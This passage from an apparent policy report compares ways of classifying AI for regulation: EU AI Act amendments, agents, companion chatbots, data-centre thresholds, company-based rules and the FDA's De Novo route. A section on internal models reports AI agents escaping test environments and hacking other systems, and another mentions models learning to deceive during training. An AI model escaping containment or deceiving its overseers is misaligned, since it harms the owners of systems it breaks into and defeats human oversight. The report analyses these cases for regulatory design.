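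The date also matters because older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. Lawmakers explained that the test applies to each type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a CV ranker in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting those duties. This gives private providers a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

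The regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on someone has a safety function, but software that predicts which floor the lift should wait at does not.

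A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its provider intended. For example, the software that chooses a lift's waiting floor would be a safety component if it could also send the lift off with its doors open. A provider therefore has to consider how its system might fail as well as what it is for.

AI that performs a safety function in machinery, such as a factory robot, can still be high-risk under the AI Act, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers will then have one main set of rules to follow. Whether workers get the same protection depends on how closely the Commission copies the original duties.

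Lawmakers also added a ninth prohibited practice. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than seven months after negotiators reached political agreement on the package on 7 May. It covers AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that produces child sexual abuse material. The main target was "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked.

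A provider breaks this ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall into the prohibited class even if its provider never meant it for this use, and can leave that class once the provider adds adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the material. The approach works well here because people can agree on what the harmful output looks like. It would be harder to apply to unfair hiring, where a single rejection letter looks much the same whether or not the decision was fair.

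### Can people classify systems correctly?

In 2023, before the Act was final, the German organisation appliedAI compared 106 company AI systems with the draft text. It put 18 per cent in the high-risk class and 42 per cent in lower-risk classes, and could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. Lawmakers have since added the exemption for minor tasks and changed several definitions, so those shares no longer describe the law, but they show how much of a draft's effect can depend on unclear wording.

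In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), who are affiliated with Siemens, studied how people apply the Act's final text. They turned the Act's tests into a web questionnaire and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven employees each classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the tool recorded how long they spent on each question and which help they opened.

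Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about product law, which requires knowing whether any of about twenty EU laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside assessment. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with the term "safety component" and the definition of an AI system. Some gave wrong answers about prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse their system, when the test was its intended use.

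Schnitzer and colleagues reported that 31 per cent had difficulty but did not report an error rate, so the study may have missed confident employees who misread a question without noticing. The study also took place in one large industrial company, where product law is unusually important, and before the Commission published its guidance on the definition of AI. A test with an answer key agreed in advance by several lawyers would show how often people are wrong. An earlier experiment by Hanif and colleagues focused on accuracy and found early signs that people without legal training could classify systems, but it used a draft of the Act.

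Honest mistakes can put a system in a class that is too strict or too mild, but companies have an incentive to choose the milder one. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the methods or measurements that put their systems in a milder class. They think the exemption for minor tasks could allow this, because providers assess themselves and the Act sets no method for calculating risk.

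The European Commission tries to close part of that loophole. Under its draft, a provider has to meet one of the four listed conditions and cannot simply argue that its system is not very risky. If a company splits a system into several modules, officials should judge them as a whole, which counters one of the tactics that Paz predicted. A provider can still call a scoring tool "preparatory", however, and nobody will check that description unless an authority opens the file.

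### Agents that act across many uses

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by operating other software. The Act has no separate class for agents, but an agent built for one purpose is fairly easy to classify. Suppose a company sells an agent that collects applications, arranges interviews, summarises CVs and drafts rejection letters. Some of those steps might be exempt if they were separate programs. Under the draft guidelines, however, linked actions are assessed together when they serve a high-risk purpose, so the agent is high-risk.

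A general office agent is harder to classify. The same user may ask it to book a flight and to pick the five best job applicants. The provider must classify the agent before selling it, but the user chooses the purpose afterwards. If the provider did not exclude recruitment, the agent is high-risk for every customer, even one who only books flights. If the provider did exclude it, asking the agent to pick applicants may change its intended purpose, which would give the employer the duties of a provider.

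Lawmakers probably did not mean one instruction to have that effect, but the Act does not specify how lasting a change has to be. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes from one company to another. In the meantime, a provider could reduce the problem by making the agent refuse to evaluate applicants, which would also be better evidence that it had excluded this use than a sentence in a contract.

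Agents appear in one new list, the codes that the July regulation added to define which kinds of AI an outside assessment body is competent to check. The last code is a residual class for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This code does not affect how strictly the Act treats an agent, and outside bodies assess only some high-risk systems, mainly products and biometrics.

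Which authority supervises an AI agent depends on who built it. According to Mondaq, the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. A national authority would normally supervise an agent that another firm built on the same model. The two authorities could therefore classify nearly identical agents differently.

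### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a system designed for ongoing personal conversation, as a friend, partner or confidant. Companionship is not a listed use, so normally only the transparency duties apply to a text-based companion. Its provider must ensure users know it is an AI system and must mark the text it generates.

Such a notice addresses deception, but most people who use a companion app already know that it is a machine. The main worry is dependence. *Label Me This* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Walker, similarly argues that a label on AI content shows how it was made but not whether it is true or who is responsible for it.

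Two other parts of the Act could apply. The Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion designed to keep lonely children talking might fall under this ban, but an authority would have to assess the likely harm in that case, probably after the harm had begun. The Act also treats emotion recognition systems, which infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, as high-risk. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice could be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed messages would not be, although the effect on the user may be the same.

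A provider's description also doesn't account for how a person's relationship with a system develops. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, point out that a robot bought for cleaning may become an elderly person's main companion without any technical change. Its intended purpose would still be cleaning.

### Classifying agents by what they are

Ning and Ding think regulators should ask what kind of entity a system is before asking how risky its use is. They would score each robot or agent as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: its independent handling of information, its physical activity, its place in human relationships, and its ability to set and pursue goals.

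The scores would put a system in one of three classes. "Confined actors", such as industrial robot arms and diagnostic software, have little social role and would remain under strengthened product law. Companies behind "socially-aware interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, would owe duties of care. "Integrated agents", which score deeply on all four dimensions and mostly do not exist yet, would have a limited form of legal personhood. Assessors would rescore a system after major updates, after a period such as twelve months, or when users reported a change in their relationship with it.

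The repeated assessment is the most useful part because it would identify the cleaning robot that became a companion. But the same robot could belong to different classes in two homes, so its maker could not know the class before selling it. Regulators would also need to ask people how attached they are to their machines, and Ning and Ding accept that social integration is the hardest dimension to measure.

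Legal personhood attracts the strongest opposition. Ning and Ding cite Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument that it could allow "responsibility laundering", in which people hide behind an AI system that takes the legal blame. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. Ning and Ding reply that they mean a practical status like a company's, which carries duties and does not imply moral worth. But they acknowledge that people have used corporate personhood to spread and blur responsibility, which weakens the comparison. Their middle class would also protect some systems from "arbitrary deactivation", and a regulator that needs to switch off a harmful companion quickly may not want to argue over whether its reasons are good enough.

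The scheme is also a poor guide to danger. A CV ranker has no social relationship with anyone, so it would probably be a confined actor, in the mildest class, although it can keep people from being hired. An agent that breaks into computer networks could be in the same class. Ning and Ding criticise the AI Act for treating a surgical robot and a deepfake generator as comparable, but the Act can classify the robot as high-risk, while a deepfake generator usually has only transparency duties. Their dimensions would work better as extra grounds for adding a use, such as companionship, to the existing list.

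### Models used only inside their developer

A developer may use a model in its own research and engineering for months before selling access to it, or may never sell it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, excludes from these duties a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

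The rules for AI systems cover more of a company's internal use, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. If a developer's European office ranks job applicants with an internal tool, the tool is high-risk, just as a purchased one would be. Writing code and running experiments are not listed uses, so an internal agent that does either would normally be in the residual class, however much access it has to the company's computers.

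This gap became a practical problem in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, citing Euronews. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

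Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The companies could say that a containment test is this kind of work, and that an accident during the test does not turn the test into a commercial release.

Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches another organisation's computers is no longer in a simulated environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check compliance. An unplanned escape fits that definition badly, so the companies' argument that it was not real-world testing is stronger than it might first appear.

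Their argument is weaker if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before release. The Commission could also argue that a provider's continuing duty to assess systemic risks covers tests of a released model on the company's own premises. For a model that the developer has never released, the Commission would have to rely on a broader reading of when the Act starts to apply to a model, and the companies would probably challenge that reading in court.

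Even a successful research defence would only remove the AI Act from the case. Article 2 requires excluded research to comply with other EU law. National laws against computer misuse may still apply to the break-ins, and the owners of the hacked systems may be able to claim damages.

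## Should the rules attach to the facility, the model, the use or the company?

A developer may have few duties under the EU AI Act for a model that it never releases, but regulators could still supervise the site that houses the computers, or the company as a whole. Each choice puts duties on different people and gives officials different information.

### A class for frontier compute facilities

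Most rules for data centres apply in the same way whether the computers inside train AI models or store photographs. A class for frontier compute facilities would instead cover sites able to train or run the most capable models. The United States has created such a class twice and abolished it both times.

The first came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also set the 10^26 FLOP threshold for models. It told the Commerce Department to define very large computing clusters and to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one. Until the department wrote its definition, the order (Federal Register, 2023) covered clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could perform 10^20 operations a second at their theoretical peak. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing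 power, but they did not need permission to build it.

If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach that threshold. On Epoch AI's figures, the cluster that probably trained GPT-4 had less than a tenth of the threshold speed, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene will have about twenty times as much as the threshold when complete. The threshold was far above the leading clusters of 2023 but would now be low for the biggest sites.

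The threshold was also high relative to the order's threshold for models. About 37,000 of those chips, running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, could take a model past 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A developer could have put 60,000 chips in each of two linked data centres and stayed outside the class. These gaps had little effect under the order, because the developer had to report the model anyway, but they would be serious for a regulator whose rules applied only to facilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

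Biden had created the second class a few days before leaving office. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that could be used to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The definition contains no number, so it would not need updating as chips improve. But an owner would struggle to apply it, because the answer depends on what competitors have built and on what counts as a reasonable time.

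The definition mattered mainly to companies that wanted to build on federal land. A lease would have required them to meet government standards for physical and cyber security, disclose their investors and buy enough new clean power to match the site's demand hour by hour. They would also have had to agree to cooperate with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed, stored or run at the site. The government was in effect using its position as landlord to get access to models. Trump revoked this order in July 2025, about five months before the target date for starting construction.

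Some proposals would go as far as licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how nuclear regulators require one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it, and discusses similar approvals for training and releasing AI models. This two-step process might suit buildings better than models, since an inspector can visit a building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that governments could supply the latest AI chips only to developers who accept oversight.

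An American export rule of January 2025 also worked by controlling chips, with a special pathway for data centres in other countries. According to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, the Commerce Department told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule's new requirements, and the US withdrew a later draft in March 2026.

The best reason for a facility class is that large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images, whereas outsiders can only guess at a developer's training compute. Officials could identify a data centre's owner before the first training run, so the case for a register of very large clusters is fairly good. The case for security standards where the most capable models are kept is also fairly good, because thieves who want a model's weights have to get into the computers that store them.

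Regulators can't easily judge how dangerous the work in a facility is from the facility itself, because its owner can use the same chips to train a model in spring and run chatbots in summer. Planners also have little need for a special AI class, because a data centre's noise, exhaust and electricity use affect the neighbours in the same way whatever it computes.

### Classes that promote and classes that restrain

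The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* abolished Biden's second class and created a new one, the "Data Center Project," for a different purpose. Such a project must require more than 100 MW of new electrical load dedicated to AI work such as training or running models. The order directs agencies to offer these projects financial support, faster environmental reviews and access to federal land, but it sets no conditions on the safety of the models.

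The order lists four ways to qualify for this help: a commitment of at least $500 million, more than 100 MW of added load, a contribution to protecting national security, or designation by one of four cabinet secretaries. A data centre must already exceed 100 MW to count as a project, so the other three routes seem redundant for data centres. They matter more for suppliers, such as turbine or transformer factories.

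Australia's proposed 100 MW threshold would require developers to bring forward new renewable generation, while the American threshold, also 100 MW, offers loans and land. Developers would therefore have a reason to understate a project's size in Australia and overstate it in the United States. A class that offers benefits can also carry conditions, but only companies that want the benefits will accept them.

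The EU uses its AI gigafactory category to promote such facilities. The law on EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, defines gigafactories by function, broadly as large, state-of-the-art facilities that can support very large AI models from development through to widespread use. The definition helps decide which projects can receive public backing and does not put safety duties on other large sites. The EU is also planning a Cloud and AI Development Act, which BCLP's *If you build it will they come* describes as a way to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years.

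Britain's designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure is mainly protective. Capacity Media's *Data centres gain protected status in UK as ‘Critical National Infrastructure’* reported that a dedicated government team would watch for threats and have priority access to the security agencies.

### Britain's Data Centre Covenant

The British government has since offered data centre developers a bargain. It published the Data Centre Covenant on 28 October 2026, the same day as its draft planning policy with the 100 MW threshold. The Covenant encourages all data centres to meet five tests, and "strategic" ones must meet them to qualify for extra government help:

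- pay a fair share of energy costs, so that households do not cover them;
- invest in the local community through an agreed plan;
- meet high environmental standards and report energy and water use each year;
- create jobs and apprenticeships, and give priority to British suppliers;
- strengthen national security, for example by providing secure computing for public services.

Some of the tests are more precise than others. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that new facilities should use no more than 1.3 times as much electricity in total as their computers use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the Covenant does not specify how much to invest in the community, and suggest that the government's expectations for renewable energy may be a guide, at £5,000 per megawatt a year for onshore wind and £700 for solar farms. A 120 MW data centre would pay £600,000 a year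 at the first rate and £84,000 at the second.

As the two law firms describe the five tests, none concerns the safety of the models trained or run at the site, so a developer could pass them all while training a dangerous model. The security test covers cyber standards and the supply of computing to the state.

The main benefit for strategic sites is a faster grid connection. About 73,000 MW of data centre demand is waiting to connect in Great Britain, where peak electricity demand from all users was about 45,000 MW in 2025. Ofgem, the energy regulator, thinks many of the waiting projects are speculative. The government plans to reserve future grid capacity for strategic sites and reallocate to them capacity that other projects give up. It may also let "exceptionally strategic" sites generate their own power until they are connected.

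The government has not defined "strategic". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that a project would need a sponsor, such as a government department or a regional mayor's authority, and that officials would judge it against a forthcoming framework document. Until the document appears, a developer has to decide whether to spend money on the tests without knowing whether the project could qualify.

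The classification also affects other developers. The Covenant raises the possibility of transferring connection contracts for dates before 2030 to strategic projects. Legal 500 notes that the government has not explained whether the existing holder would have to agree or would be compensated. Lenders may have financed a site because it had such a contract, so a class that gives priority to one project could reduce the value of another.

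A flexible definition would let ministers favour a small site that serves hospitals over a larger one that does not, which a megawatt threshold would prevent. They could still publish the factors they will consider without setting a number. Unless they publish those factors, a rejected developer will find it hard to show that officials treated it unfairly.

If status depends on conduct, a developer cannot qualify just by adding megawatts to its plans. But its conduct can change after it receives the benefits. A grid connection lasts for decades, and the government would need a way to enforce the developer's promises without cutting off a site that hospitals may depend on.

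### From models to companies

The American debate has focused on developers and their models. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses OpenAI's blueprint alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The compute-based FRONTIER Act is also before the House.

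President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any authority to license AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. But ARI reported in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. If so, developers face something close to a licensing system, with no published class defining when it applies. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

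Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should target large developers instead of particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems.

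Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers with banks. Regulators approve a medicine as a product because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products depend on how the bank is run from day to day, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

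Some dangers arise outside any one model. A spy might steal a method for training powerful models, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Regulators who assess each model separately could miss the risk of combining them.

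Company-based rules would also avoid some arguments over definitions. If a law requires a safety report for every "new model", lawyers have to decide whether a fine-tuned version or an old model with new tools counts. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in all its systems. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to increase the risk substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

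Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will become harder to count. A training run that fails may restart from an earlier point, and officials must decide whether to count the repeated work. They must also decide what to do if a model above the threshold helps invent a more efficient design that the developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would create a worse problem, because developers could escape the rules by not looking for those abilities.

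Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules for frontier AI because a model may learn to deceive people during training, before it has any users, and its eventual users will seldom be able to detect this. Such rules can also apply broadly. They give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees it. They would keep some use-based rules, and their proposal does not cover narrow systems such as insurance software.

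### Objections to company-based rules

A developer might divide its spending among several companies so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few developers. Their reply is convincing for the largest firms. But the spending figure would need its own definitions. If a developer uses the same chips to train models and serve customers, an accountant would have to decide how much of their cost is research.

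Small developers are a more serious problem. In a report published three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic company-level thresholds, such as the number of employees. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm that had built an influential model, and noted that such thresholds could also cover large companies that are only trying out AI. A threshold for AI spending would exempt an oil company with a small AI team, but it could still miss some small developers. A training run above 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so a company could do several a year and stay well below $1 billion.

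Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. They think the leading developers would still need special supervision, because the newest risks are likely to appear in their work first.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat company-level rules as a foundation for other rules. They warn that such rules do little about models that anyone can download, may turn into form-filling, and could favour established firms if they include licensing. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, but the last objection goes against their employer's interest.

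An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a self-regulatory organisation, similar to one in the US securities industry, that would supervise the companies. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. It would also have to define "frontier developer", so the problem of where to draw the line would remain.

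Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), which answers a later post by Ball, objects to governing AI as a single thing. It argues that many proposals look less precise once the layers of an AI system are separated. This is a fair objection to company-based regulation, under which regulators could supervise a developer's harmless products as closely as its riskiest ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which a model triggers the rules but the duties cover the whole company. California already does something like this by requiring larger developers to publish a company-wide risk framework once they train a model above the state's compute threshold. The compromise keeps the weaknesses of a compute trigger but lets officials look at how a company is run once the rules apply to it.

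### What each unit shows and misses

| Unit | What officials can see | Who must comply | How to avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Location, power and computing capacity | Owner or operator | Split sites or stay below a size threshold | What the computers are doing |
| Model | Training compute and test results | Developer | Train with less compute and use more when running the model | Stolen methods, sabotage and abilities added after training |
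| Use | Purpose and the people affected | Provider and deployer | Describe the purpose differently | Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model |
| Company | Spending, procedures and internal models | Developer as a whole | Divide spending between firms | Small developers and people who run published models |

The units also differ in how easily an outsider can check who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues report that when an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, many did nothing. A data centre's owner cannot easily do that, because anyone can see the building and its power line. A use is much easier to conceal, since officials would have to look inside an employer's hiring process to find out that it uses AI.

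The four also differ in how early officials can identify them. Officials can identify a large facility during construction, and a company from its accounts or spending plans. They can estimate a model's compute before training, but a use may not exist until long after the model is finished. A regulator that wants to prevent theft or an accident during training therefore needs to look at the facility or the company, while one concerned about unfair hiring has to look at the use.

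### Two sites

A developer trains a model on 10,000 chips at a site with a peak demand of 14 MW, or 1.4 kW per chip including cooling and other overheads. The chips are as fast as those in the earlier training example, so 90 days of training uses about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A second site has a peak demand of 120 MW and only runs models that other companies have trained. If overheads add 30 per cent to the power used by the computers, the two sites' rated IT loads are about 10.8 MW and 92 MW.

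The training site is below every megawatt threshold discussed so far, the lowest of which is the 15 MW proposed in New South Wales. With 100-kilowatt racks and the floor-space assumptions used earlier for Norfolk, it would fit in about 6,500 square feet, around a fifth of the city's proposed limit. Its peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s is a tenth of the 2023 order's threshold for clusters. It would still need the same planning permission as any similar building, and in Aurora the council would vote on it because the city sets no minimum size.

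Legal 500 reports that Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has newly proposed that data centres with at least 10 MW of rated IT load meet extra milestones to keep their place in the grid queue. Developers would have to show that they have a credible user for the site or will run it themselves, and that they can pay for and build it. These checks are meant to remove speculative projects, so Ofgem would learn very little from them about the AI models run there.

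The 120 MW site would face many more requirements. Norfolk's council would hold a hearing, Oro Valley would ban the site unless the town rezoned the land, and Texas would charge at least $100,000 for a study. New South Wales would require a bond of A$3.6 million and an upgrade fee of up to A$24 million. In Britain, the site would need refundable security of £28.5 million to £85.5 million under a fee that Ofgem has proposed for projects above 40 MW. But its 92 MW of IT load is below England's indicative threshold for national consent.

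In the United States, the same size would help the larger site, because more than 100 MW of new AI load would qualify it for help under the July 2025 order. The training site could not get that help, even if it produced a more important model than any running at the larger site.

| Unit | 14 MW training site | 120 MW site that runs models |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Below the earlier megawatt thresholds, but above Ofgem's proposed 10 MW | Above most thresholds, with benefits under the US order |
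| Model | Top EU class if the model is sold there, but below the American 10^26 FLOP threshold | Duties stay with the models' developers |
| Use | None until someone puts the model to a listed use | Duties fall on customers and the providers of their systems |
| Company | Depends on the developer's total AI spending | Normally none for an operator that does not develop AI |

Of the rules in the table, only the EU's model rules treat the training site differently because of what it produces. If the developer sells the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission, test the model and protect it against theft. The operator of the larger site does not take on those duties just by running other companies' models. If one customer uses a model to rank job applicants in the EU, the high-risk rules will apply to that system from December 2027, but not to the rest of the building.

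A training site can also fall outside all four kinds of rule. Suppose the developer is outside the EU, spends $300 million a year on AI and uses the model only for its own research. The building is too small for the facility thresholds, the model is below the American compute threshold, writing code and running experiments are not listed uses, and the developer's spending is below Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative $1 billion. The developer might not have to tell any regulator that the model exists.

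The rules leave a different gap at the larger site. A customer could rent some of its chips to run thousands of copies of a published model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and use them to find weaknesses in other companies' software. The site's power demand would look normal, the model's training compute would be below 10^25 FLOP, and the customer would not be a frontier developer. Criminal law would apply if the customer broke into a computer, but no class described here would require anyone to check the planned use beforehand.

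This worry is realistic. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with only about 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, with the help of a technique that uses extra compute when answering. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could verify customers' identities, automatically scan some activity for signs of misuse and look for unusual patterns of computer use. They think these checks would work best together, since a warning from one could justify a closer look. But cloud companies have privacy obligations, and a hacking operation may not use enough compute to stand out from ordinary business. Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American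 cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but the rule would not have covered customers who only ran finished ones.

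## How do other fields make a class for something new?

Regulators in other fields have also had to classify things that fit no existing class. The US FDA uses a fixed procedure to classify new kinds of medical device dozens of times a year. The United States and Britain each had to make one large decision about how to classify fusion power, and both did so before anyone had built a commercial plant.

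### A strict default with a way out

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A class I device, such as an elastic bandage, must meet general controls such as accurate labelling. A class II device must also meet special controls, which may include performance tests and which the FDA writes for each type of device. A class III device, such as an artificial heart valve, normally needs premarket approval, for which the FDA examines evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

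Most makers of class II devices reach the market by filing a notification, known as a 510(k), to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new type of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, the same class as the heart valve. According to FDA guidance, this happens "regardless of the level of risk".

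In 1997, Congress created the De Novo request, which lets a company ask FDA to classify a new device based on its risk. FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* explains that a company at first had to file a 510(k), fail to show equivalence, and then make the request within 30 days. Congress amended the law in 2012, and a company that sees no suitable predicate can now skip the 510(k). FDA set out detailed procedures in *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), partly to spare companies and its own staff the work of full premarket approval where lighter controls would be enough.

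FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes how a company requests a class for a new type of device. The company proposes class I or II, explains which controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective, and supplies test results, with clinical data where relevant. It also compares the probable benefits with the risks. FDA staff have 15 days to screen the file for completeness. They then check that no existing device type covers the device, and assess the evidence. If they send a formal request for more information, the review goes on hold and the company has 180 days to answer in full, with no extensions. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time on hold.

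If the FDA grants the request, the company may sell the device. The agency also writes a new classification regulation for that type of device, publishes any special controls, and releases a summary of the evidence. Rivals can then use the device as a predicate. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and cannot be sold. The company can apply for premarket approval, or collect better data and submit a new request.

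### How many requests succeed, and how long they take

The figures below come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) and run to 30 June 2026. The FDA's fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year of request | Received | Accepted for review | Granted | Declined | Withdrawn or lapsed | Undecided | Average days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
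| 2023 | 96 | 83 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 270 |
| 2024 | 78 | 72 | 29 | 18 | 25 | 0 | 248 |
| 2025 | 68 | 62 | 28 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 278 |
| 2026, first nine months | 48 | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 | Too few decisions |

The FDA granted 66 (43 per cent) of the 155 requests it accepted from 2023 and 2024. It declined 36, and companies withdrew the other 53 or let them lapse.

Critics complain that the route is slow, and eight or nine months is a long time for software, but FDA review accounts for only about half of that. For requests from 2024, the FDA took 121 days on average and the companies took 126. The agency met its 150-day goal in more than nine out of ten cases in each of the first three years, because the clock stops while a company prepares its answers. Both sides often use nearly all the time they have. In about two in five of the 2024 requests the FDA took at least 149 days, and in about two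 in five the company took at least 177, close to its 180-day limit. Faster FDA review would therefore shorten the wait by less than critics might hope.

The wait was once much longer. According to the FDA, requests from 2009 took an average of 651 days. The average fell to 186 days for 2013 requests, then rose to 369 for 2021 requests, during the pandemic. These figures exclude the time a company spends on trials before it applies.

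Later products have an easier path. In the FDA's radiology office, which handles many AI devices, companies that filed a 510(k) in fiscal 2024 waited 142 days on average, and 411 of the 455 notifications accepted for review succeeded. Across all kinds of device, 29 of 72 De Novo requests did. Some of that gap reflects how unusual the new devices are, but much of it comes from having a class to join. The first company pays for the evidence that opens the class, so its rivals have a reason to wait.

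### An AI device and its plan for changes

In February 2020 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to help people take ultrasound images of the heart. Sonographers train for years to do this, because a small movement of the probe changes the view. The software analyses the image as it forms, guides the user in moving the probe, and records automatically when the view is good enough. A cardiologist still interprets the images.

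In a study that Narang and colleagues reported in 2021, eight nurses with no experience of heart ultrasound learned to use the software and then scanned 30 patients each. Cardiologists judged 237 of the 240 scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's decision created a class II device type for software that guides the taking of medical images, so the maker of a rival program can now try to show that its product is equivalent.

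The FDA also accepted the company's plan for changing the software later. A maker normally has to file a new submission to make a significant change to a device. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and what counts as passing, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of an application, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

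Suppose the maker of an image-guidance program plans to support a new model of ultrasound probe. Its change plan might require the retrained program to produce usable images in at least 95 per cent of 200 test scans not used in training. If the program reaches 96 per cent, the maker can release it and file the result. If it reaches 93 per cent, the maker has to keep selling the old version. If the FDA has authorised the program only for adults, the maker has to apply again to extend it to children, because a change plan should not add a new use.

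The maker runs these tests itself, so the FDA trusts a method instead of checking each version. The plan also covers only changes the maker can foresee, so it would not help much with software whose abilities surprise its developers.

### Evidence that passes down the line

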